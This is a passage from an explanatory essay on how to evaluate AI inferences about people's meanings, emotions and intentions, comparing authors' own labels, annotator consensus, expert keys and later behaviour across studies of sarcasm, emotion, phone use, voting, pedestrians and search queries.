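On the tweet writers' own labels, a program that called every tweet sarcastic would score 0.32, so the best detector had learned almost nothing useful about what these writers meant. Scores fell partly because sarcasm is rare in this collection. If half the tweets were sarcastic, as in the dataset on which Dense-LSTM scored 0.666, the same program would score 0.667. But rarity cannot explain the result for 3CNN, which had scored 0.788 on Reddit comments, only about a fifth of which were sarcastic.

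The two highest earlier scores were for predicting tags, so the comparison is not purely between annotators and authors. A tag such as #sarcasm usually comes from the writer, but writers may add one only when they expect readers to miss the joke, and some tweets with the tag are just about sarcasm. None of the tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected had such a tag. For an older dataset, researchers removed the tags before annotators judged the tweets, and the annotators labeled 58% of the originally tagged tweets as not sarcastic.

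Annotators' backgrounds also affect how much they agree. Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. For their own test, Oprea and Magdy chose annotators who shared a gender and country. This should reduce disagreement, but it doesn't necessarily bring the labels closer to what a particular author meant.

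### Emotions in posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied emotions, which people may not be trying to communicate at all, unlike the intended meaning of a sarcastic remark. They collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outsiders then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, all since superseded, also labelled the posts.

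Kappa between the authors' labels and the outside majority ranged from 0 to 0.45 for individual emotions, for both people and models. The table shows averages across emotions.

| Majority label from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models beat both groups of people overall, mainly by finding more of the emotions that authors had marked. When the models named an emotion, they were right about as often as people were. The voting rule may account for some of the models' advantage. If three people label a post "joy", "excitement" and "gratitude" respectively, no emotion has a majority and the post gets no label, even if all three are right. For at least half of the posts, the majority label from people unlike the author contained none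 of the author's emotions. Individual annotators did better than that suggests, so an evaluator who wants to know what people can perceive should look at their separate answers as well as the vote.

Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference. The wording of the post mattered much more. Outsiders were almost always right when the author had written "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other failures were replies from Reddit discussions that the annotators couldn't see. Others were emotional-sounding posts that the author had marked as neutral.

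However, the authors' labels do not directly record what they felt when they wrote. Li and colleagues asked them which emotions each post expressed, and some posts were up to a year old. An author who reads an old post and decides that it expresses annoyance is doing nearly the same job as an annotator, but remembers more. Li and colleagues also suspected that some labels were careless, but kept them because nobody could check them. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the authors' mistakes.

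### Emotions in voices

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether a model trained on observers' ratings could predict speakers' ratings of themselves. They trained it on podcast recordings that observers had rated for *valence* (negative to positive) and *activation* (calm to excited), then graded it on two other collections in which the speakers had also rated themselves.

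Their measure is the *concordance correlation coefficient*, or CCC. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it penalises differences in level and spread:

CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

Here m_x and m_y are the two averages, s_x² and s_y² are the variances, and s_xy is the covariance, which measures how the ratings vary together. Suppose a speaker rates three clips 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and an observer rates them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but CCC is only 0.37 because the observer's ratings are always 0.3 too high. A CCC of 1 requires identical ratings, and 0 means no agreement.

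| | Model graded by observers | Model graded by speakers | Observers compared with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monologues, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| Monologues, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Acted conversations, activation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Acted conversations, valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

An evaluator with only the observers' ratings would have concluded that the model could judge how excited people were during the monologues, but the model's estimates did not agree with the speakers' own ratings. As the last column shows, the observers' ratings of activation did not agree with the speakers' either, so training the model to match observers more closely would not have solved the problem.

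Observers and speakers agreed far more about the acted conversations than about the monologues. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is because of when the speakers rated themselves. Speakers rated themselves immediately after the monologues, but the actors did so later, while watching their recordings, and so saw themselves from the same outside view as the observers. If so, the higher agreement may mean that the actors judged themselves more as observers would, not that the observers understood them better. But the actors were also performing emotions for others to see, which could also have raised agreement.

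Agreement also depended on what people were talking about. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how personally significant each passage was to its speaker, from 1 to 5. The CCC between the same model's valence estimates and the speakers' own ratings reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues and was near zero for the least significant. People may show their feelings more openly when a subject matters to them. But significant passages may also be more extreme, some very happy and others very sad, and CCC tends to be higher when ratings are more spread out. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this doesn't rule out a wider spread, because very happy and very sad passages would cancel out in such a correlation.

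### Annotators who could see the scene

Sometimes researchers can give annotators the missing context. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs of people searching a building. One person walked through it looking for coloured boxes, while the other used an incomplete map to direct the search over an audio link. Two annotators read transcripts of six of these conversations, totalling 1,142 utterances, and wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. They discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. Annotators who could also watch video from the searcher's head camera then produced the answer key in the same way.

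Three language models, all since superseded, labelled the same transcripts. Their labels agreed completely with one another but often differed from the key. An AI judge counted the differences, and the researchers checked its findings for the first conversation, which had 173 utterances.

| Labels from the transcript by | Differences the AI judge reported | Confirmed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
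| Two people, after discussion | 187 | 98 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 186 | 147 |
| o3-mini | 177 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 |

The human pair has the fewest differences once the judges' mistakes are removed, though before that it looks no better than two of the models. This ranking is tentative because each model judged its own labels while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the human ones, and because the check may not have caught differences that the judges missed. But 98 confirmed differences show that two people can agree completely and still be wrong in many places, or at least have missed much of what happened.

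Some differences arise because the transcript lacks information, not because an annotator reasoned badly. For example, it doesn't show when the searcher silently walks into another room. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish such gaps from wrong inferences that an annotator could have avoided, but their counts combine the two. The video behind their key shows what the searcher could see. This is strong evidence of where the searcher believes a box to be, as in the story about Sally's marble, but weaker evidence of what either person wanted. For goals, the key is still a consensus of outsiders, though they are better informed.

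*ProSarc* (2026) offers a less convincing comparison of annotators with and without video. Two people listened to 50 clips that were difficult for a sarcasm detector, and decided whether each was sarcastic. Agreement between them and the detector was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of judges. It fell to 0.16 when the researchers added a third person, who had watched the video. The paper concludes that people who only listen perceive sarcasm differently from people who also watch. But the third person's task was to mark where the sarcasm began, peaked and ended, and the researchers counted this person as calling all 50 clips sarcastic, which alone could explain the fall.

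### Tests that rely on consensus or experts

Psychologists have built tests that treat agreed answers as correct. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. More than 1,500 studies have used the test. GPT-4o scores above the human average, though turning the photographs upside down lowers its score more than people's.

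The test's creators took the photographs from magazines and chose the words themselves. *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* reports that at least five of eight judges had to agree on a word for it to count as correct. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) report in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* that 225 people in Britain then took a version with 40 photographs. The creators kept a photograph if at least half of these people chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. The answer key therefore contains no information from the people in the photographs.

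Higgins and colleagues checked these rules against nine later samples of between 558 and 9,267 people. They could see which wrong words people had chosen in six of the samples, and in each of those, two to four photographs broke the second rule. In a study in China, more than 60% of participants chose a "wrong" word for one photograph, so the researchers made that word the right answer. There is also little sign that the test measures a single ability. If it did, people who got one photograph right would tend to get others right, but the typical correlation between scores on two photographs was only 0.12.

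The four options may also create some of the agreement. The Psychologist reports on a version in which people described the eyes in their own words. Only about 40% of their answers even matched the official answer on whether the state was positive or negative.

Critics of the test go further in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, arguing that doubts about such tests weaken the evidence that autistic adults lack theory of mind. Murphy and Hall, who defend the test, reply that the critics confuse poor reporting of validity with poor validity, and give too little weight to how scores relate to things outside the test. *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes…* (2024), the critics' response, summarises and rejects these objections. The test might still identify people with social difficulties even if its answers are only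 conventions, but that would not show that the answers record what the people in the magazines felt. GPT-4o's high score shows that it can pick the word most people would pick.

Tests of emotional intelligence use written situations instead. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six language models took five of these tests and averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Experts supplied the answer key for one of the tests. The keys for the other four came from theories, such as one about which judgements of a situation produce which emotions.

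This is good evidence that the models know how emotions usually work. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models also beat people on two tests whose questions are not all public. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions and answers, and people found these about as hard as the originals. But Alfonso is fictional, and unlike Sally's belief about her marble, his relief does not follow from the story. A real employee who had hoped to confront the supervisor might feel regret instead. The most typical answer scores best on these tests, so an assistant that always assumed its user was typical could do well on them.

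Mayer, Caruso and colleagues have reconsidered the answer key for another such test several times. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) explains that they first scored answers by general consensus. Critics objected that this might fail to identify people who understand emotions unusually well, since those people will disagree with the majority. The researchers then used experts instead, giving an answer chosen by 81% of the experts a score of 0.81. For the latest version, eight psychologists consulted research summaries, discussed their disagreements and removed questions without a clear answer.

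They also considered asking the person whose emotions the question was about, but rejected this partly because it works only for some questions and partly because that person "may respond idiosyncratically". That is a sensible reason when testing general knowledge about emotions, but an AI that has to understand one particular user needs to get that user's idiosyncratic response right. Removing disputed questions causes a similar problem, because the test then covers only the cases that experts find clear.

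Experts agree less when a question is about intentions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (typical kappa 0.77), but much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29). Kumar and colleagues point out that intentions are not visible in a transcript, so annotators who have to judge them are partly guessing. Outsiders who label search queries or chat logs have the same problem.

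Kumar and colleagues use the level of agreement among experts as a benchmark for the AI, rather than treating the experts' labels as the truth. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Reporting the result this way is fairer because it does not penalise a model for failing to match labels on which experts differ. But some of the questions asked whether a reply would make the other person feel understood, and the person who received the reply is the best judge of that.

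### When the audience is the right judge

For some purposes, an evaluator wants to know how outsiders read a text. Li and colleagues accept third-party labels for detecting toxic comments and hate speech, where a range of readers' perceptions is useful. Oprea and Magdy distinguish studying a writer's opinions, which depends on what the writer meant, from detecting hate speech, which also depends on how different audiences may take a text. If someone posts a threat as a joke and most readers are frightened, a moderator needs to know that, whatever the writer says. An assistant that checks the tone of an email before someone sends it should also predict how the recipient will read it, since the sender already knows what they meant.

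Even then, a majority label can discard useful information. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a task in which a model reads a remark, a reply and some information about the annotators, then predicts how sarcastic each annotator found the reply on a scale from 1 to 6. Here each rating is a first-party label because it records the annotator's own perception, so two people can rate the same reply 1 and 6 and both be right. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends that researchers who publish labels also analyse the patterns of disagreement, which would let evaluators see when an audience is divided.

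First-party labels can't always overrule third-party ones either. Oprea and Magdy received 1,236 tweets that their authors called sarcastic, and kept 777. They discarded some for reasons such as a survey completed too quickly, and others because a linguist found the author's explanation unclear or unjustified. They discarded only one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets, so most of the rejections probably concerned the sarcastic tweets themselves rather than careless participants. Their labels therefore record what authors said they meant, but only when an outsider found the explanation convincing. This filtering may have removed real mistakes, but it may also have removed genuine sarcasm that its author explained badly.

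Evaluators who can collect labels from both writers and annotators should keep them separate. In Oprea and Magdy's table, the writers and the annotators disagree about 76 tweets. An AI that gives one answer per tweet will be wrong about each of the 76 by one standard or the other. If the evaluator asks separately what the writer meant and how most readers will take it, the AI can be right about both.

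## Checking an inference against what the person does next

If an AI infers that someone intends to visit Lisbon this spring, an evaluator can wait and see whether they go. This kind of check, behavioural validation, doesn't depend on the person's introspection or an annotator's opinion about what the person intends. Phones and public registers already record much of what people do, and an AI that makes its prediction before the event cannot have seen the outcome. However, the evaluator observes only actions, and so has to assume which actions a given intention would lead to.

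### Predicting the next two minutes of phone use

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes LongNAP, a program that predicts what a particular person will do next on their phone. The researchers took 1.9 million screenshots from an existing archive, covering four weeks of phone use by 20 people in 2021. A model turned the screenshots into 359,219 short descriptions of actions, each spanning about 15 seconds.

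LongNAP predicts a person's next eight actions, or about two minutes of phone use, from their last 16. It first writes a guess about what is going on and uses it to search its notes from earlier occasions, then revises the guess and makes its prediction. In the paper's example, a researcher has just read reviews of a paper. LongNAP finds notes about the researcher's habit of sharing out work and predicts a message to the co-authors. During training, another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the predictions with what the person did and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and LongNAP learns to score higher. In the main experiment, each person had their own copy, trained on their first two weeks and tested on their fourth week.

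LongNAP's predictions averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, Gemini with examples from the person's past. About 17% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means the main actions were right but the order or some details were wrong. To measure LongNAP's confidence, Shaikh and colleagues had it make 20 predictions for the same moment and checked how similar they were. In the most confident tenth of cases, 26% of predictions reached 0.5.

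Getting 17% right is more impressive than it sounds, because people can do thousands of different things on a phone. But scores also depend on how repetitive a person's habits are. One participant used their phone almost only for online surveys. Given only this person's latest actions, Gemini scored 0.40, compared with an average of 0.26 across all 20 people. A model can easily predict that someone halfway through a survey will click "Next" without knowing whether they are doing it for money or out of boredom.

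LongNAP's notes describe people's habits and preferences, but nobody checked whether these descriptions were true. A version trained without written reasoning averaged 0.30 on five of the participants, compared with 0.38 for the full program, so the reasoning helps with prediction. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning describes people correctly, because some of it works simply as a search query, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

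### Errors in the record of behaviour

LongNAP's answer key consists of a model's captions, which may misdescribe what people did. To check the captioning method, one researcher recorded three ten-minute sessions on a computer, and two researchers wrote 354 descriptions of the actions. Gemini compared the captions with these descriptions. The average similarity was 0.70 when the captioning model also had a log of clicks and keystrokes, and 0.60 when it had only screenshots. The phone archive contained no such log, so 0.60 is the better guide to the accuracy of its captions, although the method may be more or less accurate on phones than on computers.

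If the phone captions are about as good, even a forecast identical to a careful human description of what happened would average only about 0.60. Some of LongNAP's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the captions used as the answer key. Caption errors can also raise its score. LongNAP was trained on captions produced the same way as the test captions, so it may have learned the captioning model's habitual phrases and mistakes and scored higher by repeating them.

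The same model scored LongNAP's predictions in training and in the test, so LongNAP could have learned to make predictions that this model scores highly. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions themselves, and LongNAP's won 79% of its comparisons. This is good evidence that the judge did not create LongNAP's advantage. But the researchers judged the predictions against the captions, so they could not have noticed when a caption was wrong. Researchers could measure how much the captions matter by having people describe a sample of the phone recordings, then scoring predictions against both those descriptions and the captions.

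### The gap between intending and acting

Even a complete record of what people did would not fully reveal what they intended. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) summarises 465 studies in which people stated their intentions and researchers later measured what they did. The average correlation was 0.42, so differences in stated intentions account for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the differences in behaviour.

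Even this correlation may exaggerate the influence of intentions, because people who already exercise, for example, tend to both intend to exercise and do it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) avoids this problem by combining 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations relative to the untreated groups, but behaviour by only 0.36.

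Intentions may not account for all of the 0.36. Conner and Norman report that in 15 further experiments, the treatment hardly affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. It may have worked in other ways, such as making people more confident that they could succeed.

Sometimes people fail to act because they have changed their minds. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions were less stable. People may also fail to act because acting is difficult. Their intentions to look after their health predict their behaviour less well when they live in more deprived circumstances, possibly because they have less time and money to carry them out. Checking inferences against behaviour would then more often miss intentions that poorer people did have, so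 an AI that understood rich and poor users equally well would appear to understand the poor ones less well.

### Stated plans and voting records

Public records in the United States show who voted, so researchers can directly compare people's plans to vote with what they did. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 interviews conducted before three elections to these records.

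| Election | What callers asked about | Voted, among those who said they would | Voted, among those who said they would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, president | The chances that they would vote | 87% | 55% |
| 2009, New Jersey | Whether they planned to vote | 46% | 29% |
| 2011, Wisconsin | Whether they intended to vote | 83% | 40% |

(For 2008 and Wisconsin, the third column covers only people who gave the most certain answer.)

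Not all of these mismatches are failures to carry out an intention. In 2008, the interview ended if someone said they would not vote, so some people may have said so to get off the phone. Rogers and Aida also suggest that some were expressing disapproval of politics, and that campaigns or friends persuaded others to vote after all. The New Jersey callers contacted only Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006, so the low turnout there may be typical of occasional voters rather than people in general.

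In all three elections, past voting predicted turnout better than people's own statements did. In New Jersey, turnout was 66% among people who said they would not vote but had voted in the previous two general elections, and 40% among people who said they would vote but had voted in neither. An AI with access to voting records could therefore predict turnout better than the voters themselves, without any information about their plans. An evaluator who treated turnout as a record of intention would conclude that the AI identified people's intentions better than they did.

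Stated plans still predicted voting to some extent. Among the New Jersey voters who had missed both earlier elections, 40% of those who planned to vote did so, compared with 24% of those who did not plan to. Strangers can also sometimes tell which plans people will carry out. Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* reports that some campaign callers rated how likely people were to vote after hearing them say that they would. People rated certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' accuracy to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Some of the people who stayed home may therefore never have intended to vote. The voting record would match their intentions better than their own statements did, but we can't identify these people from turnout alone.

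An evaluator who wants to compare people's stated intentions with their later behaviour has to ask about the intentions first, and asking could change what people do. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises an experiment in a New England town in which asking people to predict whether they would vote had no significant effect on turnout. But Conner and Norman describe studies of cervical screening and sports-centre visits in which asking people about the regret they might feel affected how closely their later behaviour matched their intentions. A neutral question about plans is probably less likely to change behaviour than one that reminds people why they should carry them out.

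### Wanting to cross the road and crossing it

Designers of self-driving cars need to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the two most popular datasets for this are JAAD and PIE. PIE contains clips of 1,842 pedestrians, filmed from a car in Toronto. In *PIE* (2019), Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues explain that they could not feasibly stop pedestrians to ask what they wanted, so they had more than 700 people watch the clips and answer the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" They averaged the answers for each pedestrian and compared the average with what the pedestrian did.

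| | Crossed in front of the car | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers: wanted to cross | 512 | 898 | 1,410 |
| Viewers: did not want to cross | 2 | 430 | 432 |
| Total | 514 | 1,328 | 1,842 |

Suppose an evaluator graded inferences about whether pedestrians wanted to cross by checking whether they crossed. An AI that agreed with the viewers about every pedestrian would score 51%, while one that always answered "does not want to cross" would score 72%.

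Many of the 898 may well have crossed later. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, point out that the action label covers only crossing in front of the car that was filming. Someone who waited for the car to pass and then crossed did what they intended, but the dataset records that they did not cross. The label is sensible for deciding when to brake, but not for judging what the pedestrian wanted. A movement can also suggest an intention the person doesn't have, as when someone waiting for a bus steps into the road to see whether it is coming.

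The intention labels are themselves annotator consensus. The viewers' average ratings were very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, but Rasouli and Kotseruba call the labels an estimate, not ground truth. They refuse to use JAAD's intention labels because JAAD's annotators assumed that bystanders did not intend to cross and that everyone else did. They also found that research papers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and that both terms nearly always mean predicting the action. Readers therefore have to check what the labels record before interpreting a score.

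Separate labels for intention and action can show which part of the problem a model gets right. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained one model to predict both. It got both right in 63% of cases, only the intention in 11% and only the action in 23%. When they tested the tasks separately, a model's average precision at predicting crossings fell from 0.95 when the car was stationary to 0.16 when it was going over 30 kilometres an hour. Average precision at predicting intentions fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Fast traffic affects whether people can cross more than whether they want to. However, people rarely crossed in front of a fast car, and average precision tends to be lower for rare events, so the comparison exaggerates the model's decline.

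Intentions can also change before the person acts. *PSI* (2021), another pedestrian dataset, found that some pedestrians' intentions seemed to shift as they interacted with a driver, and that annotators disagreed about when the change happened. An evaluator therefore has to specify the moment an inference is about.

### Two wrong verdicts about Lisbon

Suppose the AI correctly infers that a person intends to visit Lisbon this spring. If the person's employer then cancels all leave in March and they stay at home, behavioural validation counts the inference as wrong.

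Suppose another person opens the flights page every evening out of habit and has no plans to travel. The AI infers that they intend to visit Lisbon and predicts they will look at fares again tomorrow. They do, so the inference counts as correct. An evaluator who waited for a trip would probably catch this mistake, but not if the person's employer happened to send them to a conference in Lisbon.

Counting attempts as well as completed actions reduces the first kind of error. Someone who asks for leave, and looks for other dates when the employer refuses, has given good evidence that they intend to travel, even if they never board a plane. The second kind is harder to detect, and it matters for an assistant that acts on its predictions. Shaikh and colleagues note that habitual procrastinators may not want a program that helps them procrastinate.

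The same action can also serve a person's intention on one occasion and distract from it on another. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, interviewed people who used YouTube both for studying and for casual browsing. They built an assistant that asks what someone intends to do and then monitors the screen for distractions. To test it, they recorded sessions of people carrying out 50 set tasks, and created examples of distraction by pairing some sessions with the intention from a different session. The assistant told matching pairs from mismatched ones with 87.8% accuracy.

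Swapping the intentions is a good control because the same recording is on task with one intention and off task with another, so a program that always treated YouTube as a distraction would do badly. But it is easy to tell that a recording of someone booking a hotel doesn't match an intention to debug code. The test would be harder if both intentions could plausibly lead to the same screen, as planning a holiday and idle curiosity can both lead to the flights page.

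The assistant also reminded 22 people of their stated intentions when they seemed to have strayed from them. By a model's estimate, they were off task 10.4% of the time with this assistant and 16.6% with a simpler reminder program. So people spend some of their time on other things even when they have just stated an intention and are reminded of it. An evaluator who checked an inferred intention against a single moment of screen activity would sometimes catch one of these lapses.

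### Making rival goals predict different actions

An action is evidence for one goal over another only if it is more likely under that goal. For two goals, A and B, the rule is

P(A | action) / P(B | action) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(action | A) / P(action | B)]

Suppose a person looking at flights to Lisbon is equally likely to want to see a friend there or to get some sun. With either goal, there is a 90% chance that they will look at fares again tomorrow. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the evaluator learns nothing about which goal they have, even though the AI predicted the action. Now suppose the flights sell out. The person might look for trains to Lisbon with probability 0.6 if they want to see the friend, and 0.1 if they want sun. A search for trains would then make seeing the friend six times as likely a goal as getting sun, raising its probability from 50% to 86%.

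An evaluator can look for changes in circumstances that have this effect. The table adds a third possibility, that the person opens the page out of habit.

| What changes | Wants to see the friend | Wants some sun | Acts out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Looks at fares again | Looks at fares again | Looks at fares again |
| Flights to Lisbon sell out | Tries trains or other dates | Tries other sunny places | Keeps opening the page |
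| A cheap flight to Seville appears | Ignores it | Considers it | May click but does not book |
| The person learns that the friend is away until June | Looks at June | Carries on | Carries on |

Blocking the usual route works because people often keep a goal even when they can't reach it in a particular way. Rasouli and Kotseruba give the example of a pedestrian who wants to reach a shop across the road. If the nearest crossing with traffic lights is too far away, the pedestrian will look for a safe gap in the traffic instead, but will still want to cross as long as they want to go to the shop.

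Offering a substitute tests whether the person wants Lisbon itself or something another place could provide. Accepting the flight to Seville is fairly good evidence that the friend was not the main reason. Turning it down is weaker evidence, because someone who wants sun may dislike Seville or be unable to get away that week.

Correcting a person's belief can show whether it caused their action. Suppose an AI infers that someone is rushing to book because they think fares rise after Easter. If the inference is right, they should stop rushing once they learn that fares usually fall, whereas someone who is rushing because they have to request leave by Friday will carry on. The test only works if the person believes the correction, so the evaluator should check that they do.

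These interventions can change the goal they are meant to reveal. An offer of a cheap flight to Seville might make someone want a holiday when they had only been browsing. Similarly, the Excel users tried features because an adviser had wrongly guessed that they needed them. Showing the offer to a random half of a group would reveal how many people book a trip because of it. Some interventions would also be dishonest, such as telling people that flights have sold out when they haven't.

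Existing logs can help avoid both problems because they include times when a flight sold out or a friend cancelled. An evaluator could grade the AI only on moments when the person's usual way of reaching a goal failed. Shaikh and colleagues averaged LongNAP's scores over all moments, so most of its score probably comes from ordinary ones, when rival goals lead to the same action. The AI should also state in advance what each goal would lead the person to do, since it is easy to make a goal fit an action afterwards.

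Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some combination of goals and planning fits any behaviour, so no set of tests can exclude every rival explanation. But an assistant deciding whether to suggest trains to Lisbon or flights to Málaga only needs to know which of two ordinary goals the person has. What the person did when the flights sold out is good evidence of that.

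## How search engines and chatbots grade their guesses about users

A search engine has to guess from a few typed words whether someone wants an air fare, a map of Lisbon or a photograph of a tram. It can't test each guess by making the flights sell out and watching what the user does next, nor can it interview all of its millions of users. Some companies question a small number of users and extrapolate. Others rely on outside readers, or on clicks and ratings.

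### Searchers and outside assessors

In 2002, the computer scientist Andrei Broder divided web searches into informational (to learn something), navigational (to reach a particular site) and transactional (to do something, such as buy a ticket). Researchers have often had people other than the searchers sort queries this way and used the labels to train and test software, although Broder called inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess".

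*Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) compared such labels with the searchers' own. Eleven academics installed a browser plugin that logged their Google queries. From time to time they filled in a form about what they had wanted from their searches of the past 48 hours, skipping any they preferred to keep private. They labelled 605 queries in total. Four of the researchers then filled in the same form as outside assessors, and at least two of them labelled each query. The table shows average kappas.

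| What the label describes | Assessors with one another | Assessors with searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| How much location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Form of result (text, image, video, map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How much time or date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| How much the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Informational, navigational or transactional | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |

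The assessors agreed moderately well with each other about whether timing mattered, but their answers bore little relation to the searchers' answers. The queries seldom contained the evidence the assessors needed. Of 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive, only two included a word about time. None of the 33 queries for which searchers wanted images, such as "photosynthesis", included a word like "picture".

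Some of the disagreement may come from searchers misclassifying their own queries. The assessors were studying the scheme, so they probably understood its categories better. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) reports unsatisfactory results both from outsiders and from searchers who classified a query they had just entered, and concludes that neither group understood the task well, despite detailed instructions. A searcher can know that they wanted a diagram of a leaf but not know how "specific" that makes the search. Asking searchers what they were looking for and having someone else classify the search would avoid this problem.

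Assessors also do better when they know why someone is searching. For *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), an outside assessor sorted 147 questions into 20 categories and agreed with the researchers' labels at a kappa of 0.84. The assessor could see the task behind each question, which the researchers considered essential for interpreting it. This figure measures agreement with the researchers, not with the people who asked the questions.

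### Choosing a labeller by what searchers preferred

Microsoft needs far more labels for Bing's search results than users will provide. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company uses a smaller set of judgements from users to decide which people or models should produce the rest. Employees, contractors and members of the public tagged results as good, neutral or bad during or soon after their own searches. Their tags gave about 2.5 million pairs of results, from about 50 countries, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller who had not done the search then scored the results, and counted as right about a pair if the searcher's preferred result got the higher score.

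| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Thomas and colleagues graded labels against the searchers' own preferences, so they could tell which labeller was right when two disagreed. If Microsoft had used its employees' labels as the answer key, GPT-4 could not have scored higher than the employees.

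Thomas and colleagues also needed the key to choose the model's instructions. In a separate experiment on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents, the key came from assessors who had written the queries. The researchers reworded one set of instructions 42 times, trying to keep the meaning the same, and the model's kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Nobody could have told from reading the versions which would work best. Picking the version that scored best could have exaggerated the model's accuracy, but in 989 of 1,000 random splits of the data, the version that did best on one half also beat the original wording on the other half.

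Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which come without the descriptions of people's needs found in Bing's test collection. The searchers' tags can also be wrong, because an eye-catching caption or an unreliable page can mislead the searcher. Knowing which of two pages a searcher prefers doesn't establish their goal, since someone planning a trip and someone daydreaming about one may both prefer the page with the clearest fares.

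Since late 2022, Bing has used language models, alongside expert labellers, for most of its measurements that don't involve live users. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work. The amount of disagreement between the assessors and the model rarely shifts much, and when Bing investigates a large shift, it finds that the model is right as often as the assessors. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) examines when evaluators should use a language model for such labels.

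### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI has published the best-known figures on what people want from a chatbot. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a model, GPT-5-mini, classify one message from each. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing without them. It chose between three labels:

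| Label | Meaning | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user wants information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan | 49% |
| Doing | The user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as a more formal version of an email | 40% |
| Expressing | The user wants neither | 11% |

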